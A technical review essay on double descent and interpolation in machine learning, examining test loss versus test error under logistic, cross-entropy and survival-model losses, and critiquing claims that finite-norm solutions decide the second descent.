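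With separable data, the norm of the trained solution goes to infinity as training continues, as does the norm of the penalized solution as the penalty vanishes. If the support vectors span all the data, one can match penalties to training times so that the distance between the two solutions tends to zero. Wu and colleagues also give a two-point dataset for which no matching keeps the distance bounded.

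### Test error, and the proofs of harmless interpolation

Rescaling the weights cannot correct a wrong direction, so Wu and colleagues also give a lower bound on the test error of every linear classifier that makes no training errors, whatever its norm. In the problems they consider, the true score depends on only k uncorrelated features, n is at least of order k ln k, and the rank d of Σ lies between two constant multiples of n ln n. They state that, with high probability, every such classifier has an excess test error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, such as from a thousand data points to a trillion. Under weak conditions, early stopping needs only polynomially many data points.

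The stated rate appears too high by a square root. Suppose we add to w* the smallest change, using only features without signal, that corrects the score of every training point whose label disagrees with w*. With the features whitened, the minimum-norm formula gives this change a squared length of order n/d. On new data it mostly reverses decisions where the true score is near zero and a wrong decision adds little to the expected error, so the excess error is also of order n/d. In this class n/d is 1/ln n, which is below the stated bound for large n. No classifier without training errors can do better than order n/d, because a fixed share of the labels disagree with w* and correcting that many scores takes a change of at least this size. The conclusion that such classifiers need exponentially many data points therefore still holds, though at the corrected rate halving the error requires squaring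 n.

This calculation also shows why the theorem does not conflict with the proofs that max-margin classifiers can be harmless. The theorem requires d to exceed n by only a logarithmic factor, while those proofs typically assume many more dimensions than data points. With d = n², the least possible harm from fitting the wrong labels would be of order 1/n. The proofs also concern test error, not test loss. A max-margin classifier can be nearly optimal at classifying while the logistic loss of the weights that converge to it goes to infinity. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the max-margin classifier in particular has a constant excess error when the variances decay fast.

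### A second descent in a loss that diverges

If the test loss goes to infinity at every model size beyond the separability threshold, it might seem that it cannot have a second descent. It can, at any fixed training time. Once training has run long enough for the weights to be close to w_SVM · ln t, the test loss is roughly ln t times the average of max(0, −y(x·w_SVM)), the amount by which w_SVM gets new cases wrong. For the earlier Gaussian mixture with 200 data points and up to 600 features, this gives:

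| Features | Norm of w_SVM | Test error | Increase in test loss when training time grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 33.8% | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 25.3% | 0.42 |
| 600 | 0.45 | 9.3% | 0.045 |

No finite solution exists at any of these sizes, and the test loss at each size keeps growing as training continues, so the curve of test loss against model size has no limit. At any sufficiently late stopping time, though, the larger model has the lower test loss, because its w_SVM has a smaller norm and misclassifies fewer test points. These figures use only the leading term, and models close to the threshold need much longer training before that term dominates.

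A plot of cross-entropy against model size therefore means little without the stopping rule.

### Cross-entropy in trained networks

The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues only partly settle whether test cross-entropy descends a second time in trained networks. They trained their image networks for a fixed budget, usually 4,000 passes through the data with Adam or 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, and mostly plotted test error rather than test loss. Their Transformers, trained for 80,000 steps, do show a peak and a second descent in test loss, even without added label noise, but these models were trained with smoothed labels, for which very large logits are not optimal.

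In *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) used plain cross-entropy and trained much longer relative to the size of the problem. Their networks had one hidden layer and classified MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset with 40 input features and ten classes. After 40,000 epochs, the test loss rose steeply where the number of parameters p was close to n, then fell again in larger networks. Test error had only a slight peak there. With squared loss, the peak is near 10n, as it was for the ten-class networks of Belkin and colleagues.

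They connect the peak to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, through a lower bound on test loss that contains the reciprocal of the Hessian's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For cross-entropy, the curvature with respect to the outputs is diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q is the vector of predicted probabilities, and it vanishes as the network becomes certain. In the experiments, every eigenvalue collapsed to zero near p = n. The proof that the bound diverges is for squared loss with a single output, so the evidence for cross-entropy is experimental.

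The training losses that Singh and colleagues report suggest a simpler explanation for the second descent in test loss. Part of it may come from larger networks having smaller outputs when training stopped. Networks at the peak reached a training loss of exactly zero at machine precision within 40,000 epochs, while larger networks just past the threshold were still above 0.00001 after 80,000. In double precision, a loss of exactly zero needs margins of about 37, while a loss of 0.00001 corresponds to a margin of about 11.5. A confident mistake therefore adds roughly three times as much to the test loss at the peak. Singh and colleagues propose that extra parameters prevent or greatly slow the approach to these flat solutions, but they leave the question open.

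Cheng and Spiegel report the clearest case of a second descent in cross-entropy. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 128, or 512 passes through the data, without weight decay, momentum or early stopping. Test cross-entropy peaked near the threshold both when 20 per cent of the labels were randomised and when all of them were.

The fully random case isolates the effect of confidence. Every predictor then has a refinement error of ln 10, or 2.30, and the expected test error is 90 per cent at every width. At the width where individual networks had an average loss of 8.66, the remaining 6.36 is all calibration error. So cross-entropy can peak and descend a second time with no change in the expected classification error. In the 20 per cent case, the test labels used to measure cross-entropy had the same noise, so even a network that always recognised the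 true class would have a high loss if it were certain.

Averaging over sampled networks removed the pronounced peak, as described earlier, but the sampler also included a Gaussian prior on the weights, which acts like a penalty on the squared norm. The comparison with ordinary networks therefore changes both the averaging and the prior. Cheng and Spiegel also averaged ordinary networks without the prior. With 20 per cent noise, the test error of an average over 32 or 64 networks fell steadily with width. With fully random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the cross-entropy peak but did not remove it. Averaging helps by itself, but it remains unclear how much of the remaining improvement is due to the prior.

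### A peak in loss with bounded parameters

Loss can peak without a matching peak in error even when the weights can't grow without limit. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) trained an electronic circuit of 32 self-adjusting resistive elements to separate two classes of points in a plane. Each element's conductance is positive and limited in range. They used a squared hinge loss, which is zero once an output is far enough on the correct side, and flipped 7 per cent of the training labels.

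The circuit has a fixed size, so the researchers varied the number of training points from 1 to 64. Each run ended when the parameters settled or the training error reached zero. As the number of points fell, test classification error rose steadily, but test hinge loss rose to a peak at five points and then dropped sharply. Around the peak, the circuit could only just fit its data and did so with abrupt changes in output, which caused it to misclassify some test points by a large margin. With fewer points, a function that changed more gradually was enough to fit the data.

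Here finite parameters can reach zero loss, and they stay within fixed limits throughout. Loss and error still behave differently because the loss depends on the size of the outputs. The peak also depended on the training method, and it disappeared with the standard method because that method could not fit the data precisely enough near the transition.

### How often double descent matters in practice

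Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent is an edge case that rarely occurs when people train models for real use. They cite scaling studies of vision transformers, where it generally does not appear, as well as the language models mentioned earlier. They attribute its absence to regularisation, in which they include the noise in stochastic gradient descent as well as explicit penalties and early stopping. They add that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity for nonlinear models, so the peak may partly result from using it as the horizontal axis.

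The experiments support most of this. Nakkiran and colleagues found no setting in which more data hurt once they stopped training at the best time. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that larger models consistently had lower test error, but that test error did not always peak at the threshold.

Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them, are a partial exception. They train with squared loss, and Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, find that their test loss does peak. The peak is hard to see because training combines each of n images with m different samples of noise. In the paper's random-features model, the test loss starts to rise at a model size of order n but peaks only at order nm. Since m is often in the thousands, practical models are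 on the rising part of the curve.

Past the peak the test loss falls again, but it levels off above its earlier minimum. The exact solution for the training images is a function that reproduces those images, and a larger network approximates it more closely. A finite solution under squared loss therefore does not guarantee a low test loss, because it can be the wrong function. Large regularised models did better than unregularised models of any size, both in the theory with the best ridge penalty and in image networks of up to 240 million parameters with early stopping.

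Overconfidence is a more common problem than the double-descent peak. According to Berta and colleagues, models that see a large dataset only once during pretraining are often well calibrated, but training for many epochs still produces miscalibrated classifiers, and well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration during fine-tuning. Someone who monitors only accuracy will miss this, because the predicted probabilities can get much worse while the classifications stay the same.

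## Survival models and the claim that finite norm decides the second descent

Liu and colleagues base their claim on four neural-network survival models. They expect a clear second descent in test loss only when finite weights attain the lowest training loss. Except on some special datasets, none of the four models has such weights, yet one of them shows a clear second descent.

### Event times that are only partly known

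A medical study usually ends before every patient has had the event being studied, such as a relapse, and some patients leave early. If a patient leaves after three years without a relapse, the researchers know only that any relapse comes later. Statisticians call this time right-censored. Each subject i therefore has features xᵢ, an observed time Tᵢ, and an indicator δᵢ that is 1 if the event happened at Tᵢ and 0 if the time is censored.

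Fitting the data exactly under squared loss means reproducing each subject's label, but a censored subject has no label. Any prediction beyond three years is equally consistent with the data for the patient above. Most survival models predict a probability distribution over times or rank subjects by risk, rather than predicting a single time.

Researchers therefore usually train survival models by maximum likelihood. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, derive the loss by assuming that censoring is independent of the event time. A subject with an event at time t contributes −ln f(t), where f(t) is the model's probability of an event at t. A subject censored at t contributes −ln S(t), where S(t) is the model's probability of surviving past t.

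With discrete times, this loss is zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to every observed event time and to every censored subject surviving past the censoring time. With continuous times, f is a density and has no upper limit, so a model that could place ever taller spikes at the observed event times would lower the loss without limit. Liu and colleagues avoid specifying what an exact fit means by defining interpolation through the infimum of the training loss. Their negative results concern whether finite weights attain that infimum.

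### The DeepSurv proof

DeepSurv is a neural-network version of the Cox model, the standard regression model in medical statistics. The network gives each subject a risk score z(x). The subject's hazard, which is the rate of events among people who have not yet had one, is λ₀(t)e^(z(x)), where the baseline λ₀(t) is the same for everyone.

Training uses only the order of events. The risk set Rᵢ contains everyone still under observation when subject i has the event, including i. The loss for that event is minus the logarithm of the probability that i, out of everyone in Rᵢ, would be the one to have it. The baseline cancels, and the total loss is

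L = Σ over events i of ln(1 + Σ over other j in Rᵢ of e^(−(zᵢ − zⱼ))).

Suppose that no two subjects have the same features or the same observed time. To see that the infimum is zero, give each subject the score −Tᵢ. A network with enough hidden units can produce these scores because all the inputs differ. Everyone else in the risk set of event i has a later time than i and so a lower score. Let γ be the smallest of these gaps, and let kᵢ be the number of other people in Rᵢ. Multiplying the last layer's weights by c makes every gap at least cγ, so the loss for event i is at most

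ln(1 + kᵢe^(−cγ)),

which tends to zero as c grows. The loss is never negative, so its infimum is zero and DeepSurv admits interpolation.

No finite weights attain this infimum. Finite weights give finite scores, so every exponential in the formula is positive, which makes the loss positive for any event with someone else still at risk.

The proof also shows how large the scores must become. If the total loss is at most ε, each exponential is at most e^ε − 1, so every gap zᵢ − zⱼ is at least ln(1/(e^ε − 1)), or roughly ln(1/ε). Write the score as w·f(x) + b, where f(x) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. Each gap equals w·(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)), which gives

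‖w‖ ≥ ln(1/(e^ε − 1)) / max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ‖w‖ must go to infinity, but this follows only if the hidden outputs stay bounded, as they do with sigmoid units. With the activation max(0, z), the weights in earlier layers can grow while w stays fixed. The norm of all the weights together must still diverge, for the same reason as with logistic loss.

For example, patient A relapses after one year and patient B after two, while patient C leaves after three years without a relapse. With scores of c, 0 and −c, the loss is 1.79 at c = 0, 0.72 at c = 1 and 0.013 at c = 5. Patient C has no term in the loss but still has to score below the other two.

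A finite solution does exist in a few cases. If the only event happens to the last person under observation, the loss is zero whatever the weights. If a study records every subject's event on the same date, each subject would have to outrank all the others, so the model does best by giving them all equal scores.

### What statisticians already knew about the Cox model

The ordinary Cox model has a linear score, z = x·w. *A Modern Theory for High-dimensional Cox Regression Models* (Zhang, Zhou and Ye, 2022) starts from a condition for the existence of a finite solution that Jacobsen published in 1989. If the feature differences between events and their risk sets span the whole feature space, there is no finite solution exactly when some nonzero direction b satisfies b·xᵢ ≥ b·xⱼ for every event i and every other person j at risk at that time. The existence of such a direction is the Cox model's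 counterpart of linear separability.

For Gaussian features, Zhang and colleagues prove that the finite solution disappears at a sharp threshold in d/n, as in logistic regression. If the features carry no information and there is no censoring, their formula gives a threshold of d/n = 1, twice the logistic value, because a linear score then has to reproduce the complete order of the event times, which is harder than separating two classes. For 100 subjects, the formula gives a threshold of around 95 features.

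Censoring lowers the threshold because it removes comparisons that the score has to get right. Zhang and colleagues calculated the threshold for four censoring distributions, and heavier censoring moved it to fewer features in every case. In simulations of one of these distributions, with 500 subjects and 500 datasets per setting, the observed boundary agreed well with the predicted one.

Medical statisticians call the problem "monotone likelihood". Yoneoka and Saito (2015), in *A Statistical Note on Analyzing and Interpreting Individual-Level Epidemiological Data*, warn that when events are rare, the likelihood can converge while some estimates go to infinity. *Using threshold Cox models to estimate change points in exposure-response relationships* uses Firth's penalty to address this in a silicosis dataset where more than 99 per cent of subjects are censored. The penalty adds half the log-determinant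 of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. As the predictions approach certainty, the information goes to zero and this term falls without limit, so the coefficients that maximize the penalized likelihood are finite.

The DeepSurv theorem therefore extends a known distinction from linear scores to neural networks.

### Three models that divide time into intervals

The other three models divide the follow-up time into m intervals, and their networks have one logit zⱼ for each interval.

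**PC-Hazard**, which Kvamme and Borgan introduced, assumes a constant hazard within each interval. The hazard accumulated over the whole of interval j is ηⱼ = ln(1 + e^(zⱼ)). For a subject last observed a fraction ρ of the way through interval j, the loss is

−δ ln ηⱼ + ρηⱼ + η₁ + … + ηⱼ₋₁.

This is the total hazard accumulated during observation, minus the logarithm of the hazard at the event if there was one. If the subject had the event, the terms containing ηⱼ are −ln ηⱼ + ρηⱼ. Their derivative, −1/ηⱼ + ρ, is zero at ηⱼ = 1/ρ, where the two terms sum to 1 + ln ρ. The logit at this minimum is finite. For an event halfway through the interval, ηⱼ is 2 and the logit is ln(e² − 1), about 1.85.

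Each earlier interval adds ηₖ to the loss, and ηₖ approaches zero only as its logit goes to minus infinity. For a censored subject, the same is true of every interval up to the last observation. A large enough network can therefore bring the loss as close as we like to the sum of 1 + ln ρᵢ over all events, but no finite weights attain it. (The paper's proof that PC-Hazard admits interpolation gives the infimum as zero, but the later proof about finite weights has the correct sum.)

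This is the pattern found earlier for Poisson loss, where positive counts have finite optima and zero counts do not. Kvamme and Borgan point out that a piecewise constant hazard gives a likelihood proportional to a Poisson likelihood. An interval that a subject survives corresponds to a count of zero.

PC-Hazard has a finite solution if every subject has the event in the first interval. It can also have one if many subjects share the same features. Suppose two of ten patients with identical features have the event in some interval, and the ten are observed for a total of eight interval lengths within it. The best η for that interval is then 2/8, however large the network is. If the features are just a few categories, a finite solution exists as long as every group of subjects with the same features has at least one event in each interval that any of its members enters.

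**Nnet-Survival** treats each interval that a subject enters as a separate two-class problem: the event either happens in that interval or it doesn't. The loss is the sum of the logistic losses,

ln(1 + e^(−zⱼ)) for the interval with the event, and ln(1 + e^(zₖ)) for each interval k survived.

If all subjects have different features, a large enough network can bring every term close to zero, but only by driving every relevant logit toward plus or minus infinity. As in ordinary logistic regression, a finite solution requires conflicting outcomes, such as two subjects with identical features where one has the event in the first interval and the other survives it.

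**N-MTLR**, short for neural multi-task logistic regression, gives each interval a probability

pⱼ = e^(Cⱼ) / (e^(C₁) + … + e^(C_m)), where Cⱼ = zⱼ + … + z_m.

The loss is −ln pⱼ for an event in interval j, and −ln(pⱼ₊₁ + … + p_m) for a subject censored there. With at least two intervals, finite logits never give an interval a probability of exactly 1. A loss of ε requires a gap of order ln(1/ε) between the cumulative logits C, so the weights again have to diverge as ε approaches 0.

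Liu and colleagues' formula for N-MTLR leaves out the possibility of surviving past the last interval, so a subject censored in that interval has an infinite loss. The version in Kvamme and Borgan includes this possibility. In the simulations below, roughly a tenth of the subjects reach the end of the study without an event, so the code must have handled them in a way the formula doesn't show.

All four models can interpolate, but none can do so with a finite norm outside the special cases. For Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR, the paper also states that mn parameters are enough to interpolate, which is 70,000 for 20 intervals and 3,500 subjects. The proof gives every output its own parameter, as in a lookup table, so it doesn't show how wide an actual network has to be.

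### The simulations

Liu and colleagues then trained all four models on simulated data with 3,500 subjects, about 55 per cent censored. The data had 200 covariates, or features, of which 50 affected the hazard. For DeepSurv they used 60 covariates so that moderately wide networks could reach the threshold. They used no weight decay, dropout or other explicit regularisation.

The researchers trained two-layer networks. For each width, they tried 24 combinations of batch size and learning rate, with 30 independent runs of each, and stopped a run once its training loss was no longer falling substantially. They averaged the 30 runs and reported the median across the 24 combinations. A few lucky runs therefore don't explain the curves, but a median of averages hides how much the results varied between runs and settings.

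| Model | Covariates | Intervals | Test loss as the network gets wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 60 | None | Falls, rises sharply near the threshold, then drifts down slightly to a high plateau |
| PC-Hazard | 200 | 50 | Falls, rises to a peak, then clearly falls again |
| Nnet-Survival | 200 | 20 | Falls, levels off, rises to a higher plateau, then explodes |
| N-MTLR | 200 | 20 | Falls, levels off, then rises again |

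Even for PC-Hazard, the test loss after the second descent stayed above its earlier minimum, so the best network was always fairly small.

In the DeepSurv results, the training loss falls far below any meaningful value. The true risk scores would give a training loss of about 6.646, evidently an average per event, which means they typically give the subject who has the event a probability of only about 1 in 770. The fitted networks brought the training loss close to zero, so they gave that subject a probability near 1. Once the training loss fell below 6.646, the network's scores quickly became much larger than the true ones.

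The weak signal also limits what these simulations can show about large networks in general. The true log-hazard was typically about 0.35 in size, so most subjects' hazards were within a factor of two of the baseline. A weak signal limits the second descent in linear regression too. With independent features of equal variance and a signal no stronger than the noise, the minimum-norm interpolator never does better on average than predicting zero.

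### Does a finite solution decide the second descent?

PC-Hazard shows that test loss can descend a second time without a finite solution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain it by arguing that the PC-Hazard loss approaches its infimum exponentially fast as the logits grow, which creates a broad, nearly flat region that training can reach with finite weights. In the other models, they suggest, the gradients for different outputs conflict or shrink at different rates, so no such region forms. They describe this as a conceptual framework, not a formal result, and say that their theory guarantees neither the presence nor the absence of double descent.

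Exponential decay cannot be what sets PC-Hazard apart, because the other losses decay in the same way. In all four models, coming within a small ε of the infimum takes logits or gaps of order ln(1/ε). The match with Nnet-Survival is even closer. For an interval that a subject survives, the Nnet-Survival loss is ln(1 + e^z), which is exactly PC-Hazard's η. The survived intervals that supposedly make the PC-Hazard loss flatten out therefore contribute the same amount to both. (The interval in which censoring occurs is an exception, since PC-Hazard counts only the observed part of it.)

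The two losses differ mainly in the interval with the event. Nnet-Survival pushes the logit for that interval towards plus infinity, while PC-Hazard has a finite target for it. None of the other three models has a finite target for any output. This difference may limit the overconfident predictions that raise PC-Hazard's test loss. If so, finiteness would matter after all, but for individual outputs and not only for the solution as a whole. However, a finite target can still be very large. An event that falls one thousandth of the way into its interval has a target of η = 1,000, and with some 1,600 events, one or two will probably fall that early.

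The difference may also be due to the number of intervals, which is 50 for PC-Hazard and 20 for Nnet-Survival and N-MTLR. In simulations with regularised networks, Kvamme and Borgan found that the number of intervals and the size of the training set affected performance much more than the choice between PC-Hazard, Nnet-Survival and a model equivalent to N-MTLR. Running all three on the same intervals would be an easy way to check this.

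The conflicting-gradients explanation is also doubtful for N-MTLR. Kvamme and Borgan show that the model's cumulative sums only rewrite an ordinary softmax, the standard way of turning logits into class probabilities. Both versions can represent the same functions, because an invertible change to the last layer's weights converts one into the other. The sums could still affect the path that training takes, and Kvamme and Borgan warn that they can cause numerical instability when there are many intervals, but the paper reports no gradient measurements.

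A more basic problem is that none of the four models in the experiment has a finite solution, so differences between their curves cannot show what having one would change. A better test would be to train the same Nnet-Survival network with and without smoothed labels, because smoothing gives every logit in the loss a finite target and changes little else.

A finite solution does not guarantee a second descent either. In the linear regressions that Chen and colleagues constructed, an exact fit with finite weights exists at every size past the threshold, yet one can choose features so that each addition raises the test loss. A finite solution also does not guarantee good predictions. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) studies minimum-norm interpolators in linear regression when a few directions have much larger variance than the rest. The weights are always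 finite, but overfitting can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on how strong those directions are and how well the target lines up with them.

The evidence from classification is also weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. Kini and Thrampoulidis, whom they cite for the claim that logistic loss produces almost no second descent, found clear double descent in test error for both losses, although the logistic curve was less sensitive to model size. In the Gaussian-mixture example with logistic loss, test error fell from 37 to 9 per cent after the finite solution had disappeared.

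That comparison also mixes two measures, since the survival curves show test loss and the classification curves show test error. Multiplying all of DeepSurv's scores by ten leaves the ranking of subjects unchanged but can greatly increase the test loss. The high plateau could therefore reflect poor rankings, oversized scores or both. The stopping rule matters too, as it does for cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues compared the size of the outputs with the true values only for DeepSurv and did not track any model's weight norm.

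Measuring ranking and calibration separately would help to settle this. In *Isotonic Survival Regression*, Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026) report that neural-network Cox models often predict poorly calibrated survival probabilities, and they correct these probabilities after training without affecting how well the model ranks subjects by risk. If the second descent becomes clear after such a correction, the growing scores had obscured it. If the curve stays flat, the larger networks are no better at ranking subjects.

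Liu and colleagues still conclude, in the abstract of their paper's third version (April 2026), that overparameterisation "should not be regarded as benign for survival models". In their simulations, no large network beat the best small one, which fits this conclusion as practical advice for unregularised networks. No published reply or independent replication seems to have appeared.

Exact theory could test part of the claim without training any networks. Coolen et al. (2017) developed a theory of overfitting in regression models for time-to-event data. *Proportional asymptotics of piecewise exponential proportional hazards models* (2025) covers a simpler, ridge-penalized model related to PC-Hazard, when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of subjects. The penalty keeps the solution finite, so calculating the test loss for progressively weaker penalties would show what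 happens to the second descent as the finite solution disappears.
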